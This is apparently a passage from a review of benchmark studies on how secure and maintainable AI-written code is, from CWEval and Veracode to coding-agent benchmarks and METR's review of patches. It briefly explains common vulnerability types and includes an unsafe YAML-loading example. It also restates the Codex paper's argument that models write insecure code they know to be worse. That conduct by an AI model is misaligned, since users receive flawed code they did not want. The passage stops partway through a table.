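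DeepSeek V4 Flash has almost the same functional score as the flagship DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its gap is 5.9 points wider. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 6.3 points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A team that picked either compact model because it does as well on functional tests would have received more insecure code, and the functional score would not have shown it.

The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap is 4.8 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The two models have about the same joint score, so Flash's gap is narrower because its functional score is about five points lower. On some tasks where Pro writes a working but insecure program, Flash seems to write one that doesn't work. About 26% of Flash's working programs are insecure, compared with 30% of Pro's. Flash is also six months newer, which may explain part of its advantage.

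For Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash, the gap is misleading in the other direction. It is about as wide as the flagship's, and Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that the compact model is weaker overall but not less secure in particular. However, the compact model has a lower functional score, so a similar number of insecure programs gives it a higher conditional vulnerability rate. In an invented example, if the flagship has 80 working programs and the compact model has 60, and each has 25 that are insecure, the rates are 31% and 42%. When two models have equal gaps, the one with fewer working programs has the higher rate.

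A model's size seems to matter less than its family. Qwen's newest compact model has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and its flagship has 397 billion, yet their gaps differ by less than half a point at k = 1. The models within each of Qwen's two earlier pairs did not differ significantly at k = 1 either, although the first compact model did worse at k = 50.

### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

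Security varies widely by type of weakness, which averages over all tasks don't show. No model family has improved much at avoiding log injection (CWE-117) or HTTP response splitting (CWE-113). In response splitting, an attacker inserts line breaks into the header of a web server's response to control what follows. In both studies, nearly every working program for tasks that test for these weaknesses is insecure, whatever the model's maker, size or age.

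OpenAI's models improved somewhat on CWE-113. More than half of GPT-5's working programs avoided the weakness, though GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. Cannavale and colleagues found the weakness in 98% of GPT-5.2's working programs, but they had switched off the model's reasoning to make it comparable with older versions, which may explain the difference.

Other weaknesses have become much rarer. Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses, declined in every model family and tier that Santos de Moura and colleagues studied. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker gets a script into a web page that other people open, disappeared from the working programs of OpenAI's newest flagship model.

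Some weaknesses return in newer models. An out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), in which a program reads memory beyond the part it is supposed to use, can leak secrets. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided it completely on CWEval. In Cannavale and colleagues' tests, it appeared in 90% of GPT-4.1's working programs for the relevant tasks and in all of those from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that OpenAI's newest models do worse on it than the first ones.

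Their study contains several more reversals:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of integer overflow (CWE-190) among the newest models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate was almost zero.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro also brought back eval injection (CWE-95), where a program runs a user's text as code. Its predecessor had almost eliminated it.
- The newest flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek are all more vulnerable than earlier versions to inputs that use up a server's computing power (CWE-400).
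- OpenAI's newest compact model, GPT-5.6 Luna, does worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on more than half of the 16 weaknesses, and much worse on at least four.

These reversals show that an upgrade is not always safer, but the exact rates deserve little weight. CWEval has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so solving a single task differently can move a model's rate from 0% to 100%. Of the 144 rates that Cannavale and colleagues published for individual models and weaknesses, 128 are exactly 0% or 100%. Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples of the insecure programs and found that models from different companies made the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that the results are due to chance.

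### The disagreement about open-weight models

Cannavale and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are slowly becoming safer while open-weight models stagnate. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no such division. All five of their open-weight families narrowed the gap significantly at k = 1, and the gap for the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro (28 points) is nearly the same as for the open-weight Llama 4 Scout (29.6).

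The studies disagree mainly because they tested different model families. Llama was the only open-weight family in the first study, and its results are weak evidence about DeepSeek or MiniMax, which other companies train on different data. Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Llama and Claude because the first study had covered them. The two studies therefore differ in how far they generalise, but they don't contradict each other on any single family.

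Timing probably matters too, because the four Llama versions came out within about a year and the last one is older than nearly all the open-weight models in the second study. The last version is also hard to compare with the first three, which each have 70 billion parameters. Cannavale and colleagues chose Scout, the smallest Llama 4 model, partly because their computers could not run the largest one. Llama's security dipped with version 3.3 and then recovered, much as it did for the middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, so a fifth version might have shown an improvement.

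Progress on individual weaknesses does not consistently follow licence type either. On cross-site scripting, DeepSeek and MiniMax improved sharply, Qwen stayed at the maximum and Moonshot got worse. On path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, DeepSeek V4 Pro improved strongly, while both of Google's newest models left most of their working programs open to attack. The one clear exception is checking digital signatures (CWE-347), where only the proprietary families made real progress.

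The studies' findings about programming languages also differ, but they can both be true because a model can improve at a similar pace in every language while starting from different levels and making different mistakes. Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap developed in much the same way in all five languages of CWEval. Santos de Moura and colleagues found large differences between languages when they looked at each weakness separately. Working code had the signature weakness in 73% of cases in Go but only 4% in Python. C had the highest overall vulnerability rate for 27 of the 32 models.

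### Veracode's 80 tasks

The most widely reported figures on this question come from Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for security flaws and so benefits from evidence that AI-generated code needs scanning. It has tested more than 100 models since 2025. Its first report, in July 2025, found that models introduced a known type of vulnerability in 45% of cases, and Veracode concluded that models were getting better at coding but not at security. On average, models still avoided these vulnerabilities in only about 55% of cases in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in the summer edition.

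The summer edition of Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses (SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and outdated encryption) and four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). Each task is a function with part of its body replaced by a comment. The model fills in the missing code, and Veracode runs its own static analyser on the programs that compile.

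Veracode checks whether the programs are free of syntax errors, but not whether they do what the comment asks. In the summer ranking, the share of programs without syntax errors was 100% for ten of the 11 models and 99% for the other. Veracode contrasts these scores with the flat security results and concludes that "functional correctness is not a proxy for security". Its data can't support that claim, because a program without syntax errors can still return the wrong answer. The syntax scores are also too similar to predict differences in security.

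The lack of functional tests also means that a program could be rated secure because it does nothing. Veracode inspected a small number of programs by hand and reports that such cases are extremely rare. That is plausible for tasks this short, though the company gives no count.

Veracode's results on size broadly agree with those from Qwen. In the summer edition, models with more than 100 billion parameters passed 53% of the tasks, and both medium-sized and small models passed 51%. OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of their models, so this comparison must either leave those models out or guess their sizes. Models made for coding did no better than general ones (51% and 52%). The gap was larger between models that reason (56%) and those that don't (51%).

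Some companies' models stood out well before the average changed. In October 2025, GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of the tasks and GPT-5 passed 70%, while Veracode (2025) found that nearly all competitors had not improved or had fallen behind. Later OpenAI flagships stayed at that level. GPT-5.5 passed 68% and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70%. On CWEval, OpenAI's models also improved greatly with GPT-5 and have not improved since. The two benchmarks use different tasks and detect flaws in different ways, so their agreement makes the result more credible.

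### Why Veracode's average stayed flat while CWEval scores rose

Between 2024 and 2026, joint scores on CWEval rose in every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed. Veracode reported almost no change over much of the same period. These findings are compatible because the two evaluations average over different models, test for different weaknesses and count different things.

The longitudinal studies compare each model with its own predecessor, while Veracode averages the scores of all the models in each edition. The headline figure of 56.3% is the average for the 11 models in the summer ranking, whose scores range from 50% to 68%. If a new edition adds several models from companies whose models write less secure code, the average can stay flat even though every company's models are improving.

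Many of Veracode's other figures seem to cover a different and much older set of models. The summer results average 52% across the four languages and 49% across the four weaknesses. Each language and each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so both averages should be close to 56% for the same 11 models. The accompanying charts include models released as far back as 2023, so the breakdowns probably pool every model Veracode has tested.

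The mix of old and new models in Veracode's average matters most for cross-site scripting. Veracode gives an average pass rate of 15% and attributes the problem to a limitation of the models' architecture that more training data won't solve. But Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 50% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60%. The average changes slowly in response to such progress because it covers more than 100 models, most of them old.

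The choice of weaknesses also lowers Veracode's score. Log injection makes up a quarter of Veracode's tasks, and models pass about 12% of those. A model that failed all of them but solved every other task would score 75%. On CWEval, log injection is one of 31 types of weakness, so failing at it lowers the score much less, and progress on types that Veracode doesn't test, such as server-side request forgery, raises the score. The two benchmarks agree on log injection itself, where both show almost no progress.

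Half of Gemini's 28-point gain in the joint score came from writing more working code. Veracode's pass rate leaves out that half, because nearly all programs already compile and the rate doesn't measure whether they work. The rest of the gain came from a fall in the vulnerability rate from 44% to 30%, which is closer to what Veracode measures.

### Results for the newest models

Veracode's average pass rate rose noticeably for the first time in October 2026, to 62% (Veracode, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the record of 73%. The press release gives the previous high as 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% a year earlier. On 80 tasks, 72% and 73% both amount to about 58 passes, so the best models of October 2026 did about as well as the best model of October 2025, while the others have been catching up.

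Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, checked the arithmetic of this edition. The 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the results for the four weaknesses average only 50%. Cross-site scripting rose from 15% in July to 18%, and the other three weaknesses moved by about a point or less. Vonk could not reconcile these small changes with a six-point rise in the average, and noted that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so newer and stronger models may account for part of the increase.

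Pooling the new models' results with those of older models would explain most of the mismatch. If 18 new models joined about 100 older ones, a rise in the pooled average from 15.4% to 18% would mean the new models passed roughly a third of the cross-site scripting tasks, about twice the earlier average. By the same calculation, they passed only 13% or 14% of the log injection tasks. These figures are estimates because Veracode has not published the weighting.

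Large models scored 55% and small ones 51%, a slightly larger gap than before. Veracode also concluded that a mid-priced model with its scanner is safer than a top model without one. Vonk notes that this may be true but is also an argument for buying Veracode's scanner.

Differences between individual models are much less certain than they appear in the ranking. With 80 tasks, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about ten points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% and GPT-5.5 scored 68%, a difference of two tasks. Veracode emphasises that Sol's Python score rose from 70% to 85%, but that is only three more passes out of 20 tasks. Since the JavaScript score was unchanged, Java and C# together must have lost about one pass.

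Sonar's scans of the same two models showed the opposite trend, with vulnerabilities per line almost tripling. The companies used different tasks and scanners, and Sonar counted every vulnerability in long programs, whereas Veracode looked for one particular flaw in a short function. A buyer who had read only one of the two reports would have been misled about how confident to be in this upgrade.

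There is little evidence on how functional scores relate to security for the newest models. Veracode's October edition includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol but has no functional scores. The most recent models with both functional and security results on CWEval are GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, from July 2026, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August. The latest Claude model in either longitudinal study is Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so neither study includes Claude Fable 5.1, which has the top score on LiveCodeBench.

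Of the newest flagships, GPT-5.6 Sol has the narrowest gap between its functional and secure scores on CWEval. If its functional score is about as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, roughly one in seven of its working programs is insecure. For the best of the nine models in the benchmark's original comparison, the figure was more than one in three. Functional scores have also risen quickly. The four models in Kabanov's study solved 83–95% of its tasks, and Lagonsin reports that an earlier generation had solved 44–61%. But most of the newer models' working answers contained the flaw the task was chosen to provoke, so progress on CWEval doesn't guarantee a low vulnerability rate on such tasks.

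## Coding agents in real repositories

Developers increasingly use language models as agents. A coding agent searches an existing codebase, edits several files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises its work. It does this through a harness, the software that shows the model the files, carries out its commands and limits how long it can work. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are commercial harnesses, and SWE-agent and OpenHands are open-source ones.

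A SWE-bench score measures a model and a harness together, and changing the harness can change the ranking of models. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in three harnesses. In SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 57.0% of the tasks and Moonshot's Kimi K2 completed 21.5%. In Claude Code, they were nearly equal, at 41.4% and 40.3%.

### SusVibes: features that people once built insecurely

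These results come from SusVibes, the benchmark that supplied some of the tasks in Kabanov's study. Zhao and colleagues started from more than 20,000 changes that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They kept those in Python projects where the developers had also added tests. For each one, they went back to the version just before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature and had an agent write a request for that feature, describing only what it should do.

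The project's existing tests became the functional tests, and the tests added with the fix became the security tests. A task was valid only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, the fixed code passed both, and the code without the feature failed both. The current version has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types. The codebases average 236,000 lines, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

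One task is to write the function that checks a password at login in Django, a web framework. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password. Claude Sonnet 4's version worked, but it returned immediately when there was no usable password, so an attacker could find out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

Each cell shows the functional score followed by the joint score:

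| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% / 5.9% | 53.2% / 11.8% | 57.0% / 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.9% / 6.5% | 50.5% / 10.8% | 37.1% / 12.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 40.3% / 8.6% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 21.5% / 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% / 3.8% | 19.9% / 8.1% | 18.3% / 6.5% |

Claude had the highest functional score in every harness but the highest joint score only in OpenHands. In SWE-agent, its joint score was two tasks behind Gemini 3 Pro's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In Claude Code, it ranked third.

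Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between the functional score and the conditional vulnerability rate is +0.63. (All coefficients in this section are new calculations from the published scores.) On BaxBench and CWEval, the same correlation was close to −0.8. The 12 points come from only four models, so the positive correlation is weak evidence that better agents write less secure code. But it is not simply a result of stronger models solving harder tasks. On tasks that all four models completed, 18% of Claude's solutions were secure, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed at most 37 tasks per harness, which limits the size of this comparison.

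The agents had also received a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude in SWE-agent which weakness to avoid, its joint score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and its functional score fell to 55.4%.

### Newer agents

Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* applies an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes to new products. Endor Labs sells code security tools, so it benefits when agents do badly. Its June 2026 leaderboard lists 21 combinations of model and harness, which is enough to test the relationship better. The functional score correlates at +0.68 with the joint score but only +0.09 with the conditional vulnerability rate. Higher-scoring agents produced a larger number of secure patches because they produced more working ones, but their working patches were no more likely to be secure than those of lower-scoring agents. In Cursor, GPT-5.5 and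 Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the highest functional score at 84.9%, but their joint scores were 24.0% and 11.2%.

Security has improved a good deal since then. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports joint scores of 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Combining these results with the leaderboard shows how little of the progress was visible in functional scores. All the models in this table ran in Claude Code:

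| Model | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the functional score fell slightly while the joint score tripled. From Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, the functional score rose by 13.5 points, but the share of working patches with a vulnerability did not change.

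Like the SWE-bench tests that OpenAI audited, some of the security tests may reject valid solutions. Zhao and colleagues checked every security test by hand and rewrote the ones that depended on details of the original fix. Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose tests require something an agent could hardly guess, such as the exact wording of a long error message. It also removes solutions that a model evidently remembered from training, such as those that repeat the original programmer's comments word for word.

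*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), a successor with new tests, contains 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks of increasing size, in which the agent fills in a function, writes whole files or rebuilds a large part of the project. The security tests attack the running program. Six agents produced working solutions for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest joint score for function and security, 25.1%, and the others scored between 16.4% and 24.7%. At least 66% of every agent's working solutions were insecure. Larger tasks lowered the functional score but not security.

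Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models tested, helped write the tests and task descriptions, though it ranked near the middle. The researchers favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

### How much the harness matters for security

With GPT-5.5, Cursor's functional score was 22 points higher than Codex's, but its joint score, which counts patches that are both working and secure, was only 1.6 points higher. Cursor produced about 40 more working patches than Codex, but only about three more that were also secure. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty of a single score at two to three points, so the 1.6-point gap does not show a difference in security between the two harnesses.

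The harness made more difference with Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a functional score of 72.6% and a joint score of 29% in Cursor, compared with 59.8% and 19.0% in Claude Code. The model solved 25 tasks securely in Cursor but not in Claude Code. For 13 of these, its Claude Code patch worked but was insecure.

One of the three cases Compagna describes in detail involves LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The task was to store files under names supplied by users without letting anyone access anything outside the storage folder. The model's first draft in Claude Code checked the names everywhere. Claude Code rejected that draft because the model hadn't yet opened the file it was replacing, and the second draft left the check out of the function that lists files. The model was evidently able to guard against the risk, and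 a detail of the editing process led to the flaw.

The comparison is imperfect because Cursor was running a mix of Fable 5 variants with and without reasoning that week. It still shows that a buyer can't assume a model's security result in one harness will hold in another.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A pull request is a proposed change that other developers review before it enters a project's main code. They consider its readability and fit with the rest of the project, which tests don't measure. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In it, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each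 patch.

They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expresses the models' acceptance rates as a percentage of this baseline, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the SWE-bench score. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. This share is uncertain because, with only 47 patches, the true human baseline could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

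The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches passed the tests but broke something elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem.

Newer models with higher scores had more patches accepted, but acceptance did not rise in proportion to their scores. It rose sharply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and hardly at all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 passed the tests more often, but many of the additional passing patches fell short on code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in quality. Overall, acceptance grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best of their time are included.

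GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of the 95 tasks (61 and 63, respectively), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

The maintainers in this study did not require the models to write tests, which made acceptance easier. But each model had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments, which made acceptance harder. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. An earlier METR study used changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

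### Trade-offs between qualities

A developer can ask a model to fix quality problems in its working patch. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o, which solved 36%, 20% and 16% of 300 SWE-bench tasks. For the 17 tasks that all three had solved, the researchers asked each model to rewrite its patch to improve maintainability, security, running time or memory use.

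When asked to improve one quality of their patches, the models often made another worse or broke the patch. Only two of GPT-4o's 17 patches still worked after it tried to make them more secure. Claude, the highest-scoring model, was better at keeping its code working. At least 14 of its patches still worked under every instruction, and its rewrites reduced running time in most cases. But nearly all of them scored worse on maintainability, including those meant to improve it, so Claude was no more reliable than the other models at improving maintainability.

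The security and maintainability results deserve little weight. The CodeQL rules most often triggered under "security" are mostly code smells, such as unused variables and statements without effect. Sun and colleagues also scanned each whole repository instead of just the patch. The three models' patches had 152, 157 and 154 serious maintainability findings, so most of these were probably in the existing code. The running-time measurements don't have this problem. The test suites took 14.3 seconds on average with the human patches, 16.7 with Claude's, 17.7 with DeepSeek's and 23.3 with GPT-4o's. The three models rank in the same order by functional score, but the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

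### Code that an agent has to extend repeatedly

A patch that a maintainer would accept today can still make later changes harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 36 programs in a total of 196 stages, each time extending their own earlier code. One task starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add other programming languages and searches by code structure. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the first version has to rework it later.

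The study uses two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion shows how far complexity has piled up in a few functions:

mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(source lines)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

For example, a 36-line function with a complexity of 12 has a mass of 72. If the rest of the program is three 9-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, their masses add up to 36, and the program's erosion is 72/108, or 0.67.

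Erosion rose over the stages in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in about 76%. In one program, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. In the open-source projects, erosion rose over time in 53% of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because one large function raises erosion more in a small new program than in a mature project.

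GPT-5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, the highest share of the 15 models, and had the lowest erosion (0.49) and verbosity (0.32). This is consistent with the benchmark score being a guide to quality, but the correlation across models between the share of stages passed and erosion depends entirely on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It is −0.47 for all 15 models, just short of statistical significance, and +0.10 without those two.

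Instructions to avoid bloated code helped at the start, but in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage. The instructions cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed fell to 9.2%. Erosion and verbosity are static measures, and static measures have proved poor predictors of how hard code is to change. Orlanski and colleagues did not test whether agents were more likely to fail when extending more eroded programs.

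### One company's pull requests

Evidence from practice is more favourable. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end about 90% were labelled as AI-written.

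The share of pull requests that were reverts, which cancel an earlier pull request, fell slightly. It should have risen if much of this code had been faulty. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature.

These findings are compatible with METR's. The company's developers could correct an agent's work before and during review, whereas METR judged first attempts. The company's standard may also have changed. As automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

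A stable revert rate is good evidence against a surge of changes that visibly break the product, since teams usually notice those within days and undo them. It is much weaker evidence about security. The unsafe `find_user` function would work for almost every customer, so nobody would revert it until someone discovered the flaw. The revert rate is also weak evidence about maintainability, because developers rarely undo a working feature for being hard to read. They may repair a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

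The study also counted reverts without tracing which changes they undid, so it can't directly compare how often AI-written and human-written code was reverted. Three new Claude models came out during the period, but the company's logs don't record which model a developer used, so the data can't show whether the higher-scoring ones led to fewer reverts.

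## Why code can pass its tests and still be insecure or hard to maintain

Weak tests can explain why an unsafe program goes unnoticed, but not why a model wrote it. The proposed reasons are that requests don't mention security, that models learned from insecure code, that training rewards code only for working, and that models write too much code. Researchers have tested some of these reasons directly and others hardly at all.

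### What functional tests miss

The best-supported cause is that functional tests don't include an attacker's inputs, so the unsafe `find_user` passes them just as the safe one does. For every task in CWEval, Peng and colleagues wrote an insecure solution that also passes the functional tests. Functional tests also don't measure how clear the code is.

Ordinary tests also miss many plain mistakes. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 185 Python tasks. A team member who had not written the tasks checked them for flaws, and for 59 of the first 138 found an incorrect program that passed the tests. The reviewer also reproduced security flaws in five of the team's own reference solutions.

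The team then strengthened the tests and checked them by mutation testing. In this method, a tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many of the altered programs fail the tests. The tests used for grading caught 2,999 of 4,008 changes, or 75%. The true detection rate is probably somewhat higher, since some changes don't affect what a program does. Regrading the same programs with the stronger tests roughly doubled the gap between the best and worst models' functional scores, from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

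### Unsafe examples and safe defaults

Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples of the code that models had written for CWEval to find out which lines make working programs insecure. Many flaws came from the prompt or from the programming language's libraries.

One task is to read data in YAML, a text format often used for settings. Python's YAML library offers a loader that can run commands hidden in the text and a safe function that only reads data:

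```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=yaml.Loader)   # can run hidden commands
yaml.safe_load(text)                  # only reads data
```

The task's prompt imports the unsafe loader. About four in five of the Python programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected used it, and all of those were insecure. The rest called `safe_load` and were secure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, no working program had this flaw.

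Signed tokens show a similar effect. A token is a short text that a server gives to a user at login and checks on later visits. The signature can use any of several algorithms, and a secure program accepts only the one its programmer chose. Python's token library will not read a token unless the programmer names the algorithm, so almost every Python program names one. The insecure C, Go and JavaScript programs check the signature with the right key but accept any algorithm of the same family.

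| Task | Where models often wrote insecure code | Where they did better |
|---|---|---|
| Reading YAML | Python (80% of working programs): the prompt imports the unsafe loader | JavaScript (0%): the loader is safe by default |
| Checking signed tokens | Go (73%) and C (71%): programs accept any algorithm of the family | Python (4%): the library requires a named algorithm |
| Unpacking an archive | C and C++: programs copy an example from the prompt that doesn't check file paths | Go: most programs include their own check |
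| Calculating a formula typed by a user | JavaScript: no built-in formula parser, so programs run the text as code | Python: most programs parse the formula first |
| Putting a user's name on a web page | C: programmers must write their own function to neutralise scripts | Python and Go: one call does it |

This is fairly strong evidence that libraries matter, because the same models solved versions of the same task in different languages. Its main limits are that CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each, and that models have learned from different code in each language.

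Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or prompt offers, whether or not it is safe. The archive task only partly fits that conclusion. In Go, the prompt contained no example to copy, and most programs included a check they could have omitted. The same models could evidently guard against the danger, yet they usually omitted the check in C, where the prompt showed code without one.

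Nearly every model still gets log injection wrong, even without a bad example. The programs write the user's message into the log without removing line breaks. In the related task on web headers, they check the type of the value but leave the line breaks in it. Santos de Moura and colleagues argue that the models don't fail for lack of ability, because the fix is a single step and GPT-5 included it in more than half of its working programs for the header task.

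### Insecure training data and the Codex argument

The 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval also presented OpenAI's Codex model and argued that such models would write insecure code even when they could do better. The argument has five steps:

1. A model trained to predict the next piece of text writes code that resembles its training data.
2. Codex learned from public GitHub projects, which contain insecure code.
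3. Codex will therefore write insecure code some of the time, especially after insecure code in the prompt, even if it is able to write secure code.
4. A model is misaligned if it writes something the user doesn't want, although it could write what the user wants and could recognise which of the two the user wants.
5. Insecure code is therefore partly a matter of what a model is disposed to write, and a more capable model will not necessarily write less of it.

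The main experiment behind the third step concerned bugs rather than security. The researchers placed three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems. Codex solved fewer problems when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, so it was able to write better code than it did. The difference grew with model size, and telling Codex to write correct code despite the bugs helped only a little. For the fourth step, the researchers assumed that a little extra training would teach Codex to recognise such an instruction, but they did not test this.

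"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" examined about 30,000 programs that Codex models of different sizes wrote to set up encryption. It counted two settings as clearly insecure: RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, and the ECB mode of AES, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. The models often chose these settings, and how often they did so showed no clear trend over a tenfold range of model sizes.

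The lack of a trend is weak evidence for the fifth step, because the large models may have lacked the relevant knowledge just as the small ones did. Asking the models for secure settings could have shown whether they knew them, but the researchers did not do this.

CWEval's results for later models also show only a small effect of size. Between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the functional score rises from 53% to 69%, but the conditional vulnerability rate falls only from 50% to 48%. The larger models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had rates one to five points lower than their smaller siblings. (These rates are new calculations from the scores that Peng and colleagues published.)

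The effect of the training data remains largely untested. The Codex paper suggested removing insecure code from the data, but testing the effect of that code would require training one model with it and another without it. Learning to predict text is also a less complete description of how today's models are trained, because companies now train them further afterward.

### Asking for secure code

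If a model can write secure code but usually doesn't, asking for secure code should help without any change to the model. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding the sentence "Your code should be secure and should NOT contain any vulnerability" to CWEval's prompts. The table shows the scores before and after this addition, for a single attempt per task. The vulnerability rates are again calculated from the published scores.

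| Model | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4% → 75.2% | 44.5% → 48.2% | 41% → 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8% → 71.6% | 43.2% → 47.1% | 41% → 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% → 68.2% | 35.3% → 36.2% | 50% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8% → 65.8% | 39.6% → 36.9% | 45% → 44% |

The sentence lowered the vulnerability rate of all four models, but only by one to seven points. Llama's joint score fell because it wrote fewer working programs.

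Security reminders help more when they name specific weaknesses. On BaxBench, Vero and colleagues compared a general reminder to follow security best practices with one that listed the weaknesses the exploits would target. The general reminder clearly raised the joint scores of only the three reasoning models, perhaps because reasoning helps a model work out which dangers apply. The specific reminder gave every model they tried its highest joint score, although it usually reduced the number of working programs. On some applications, including the forum, the output was mostly insecure without reminders and almost entirely secure with them.

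Describing the application's functions more precisely doesn't have the same effect. When Vero and colleagues replaced a plain English description with a formal specification, GPT-4o's functional score rose by 9.6 points, but its joint score rose by only 1.9 because most of the additional working programs were insecure.

Few developers can list in advance every weakness an attacker might exploit. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tested a more realistic alternative, in which a tool selects general security requirements for each task from a manual and passes them to the model. The study's author wrote the manual and built the tool, so has an interest in good results. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the BaxBench applications and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the DualGauge programs, both with one attempt per task.

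| Benchmark and prompt | Working | Working and secure | Conditional vulnerability rate |
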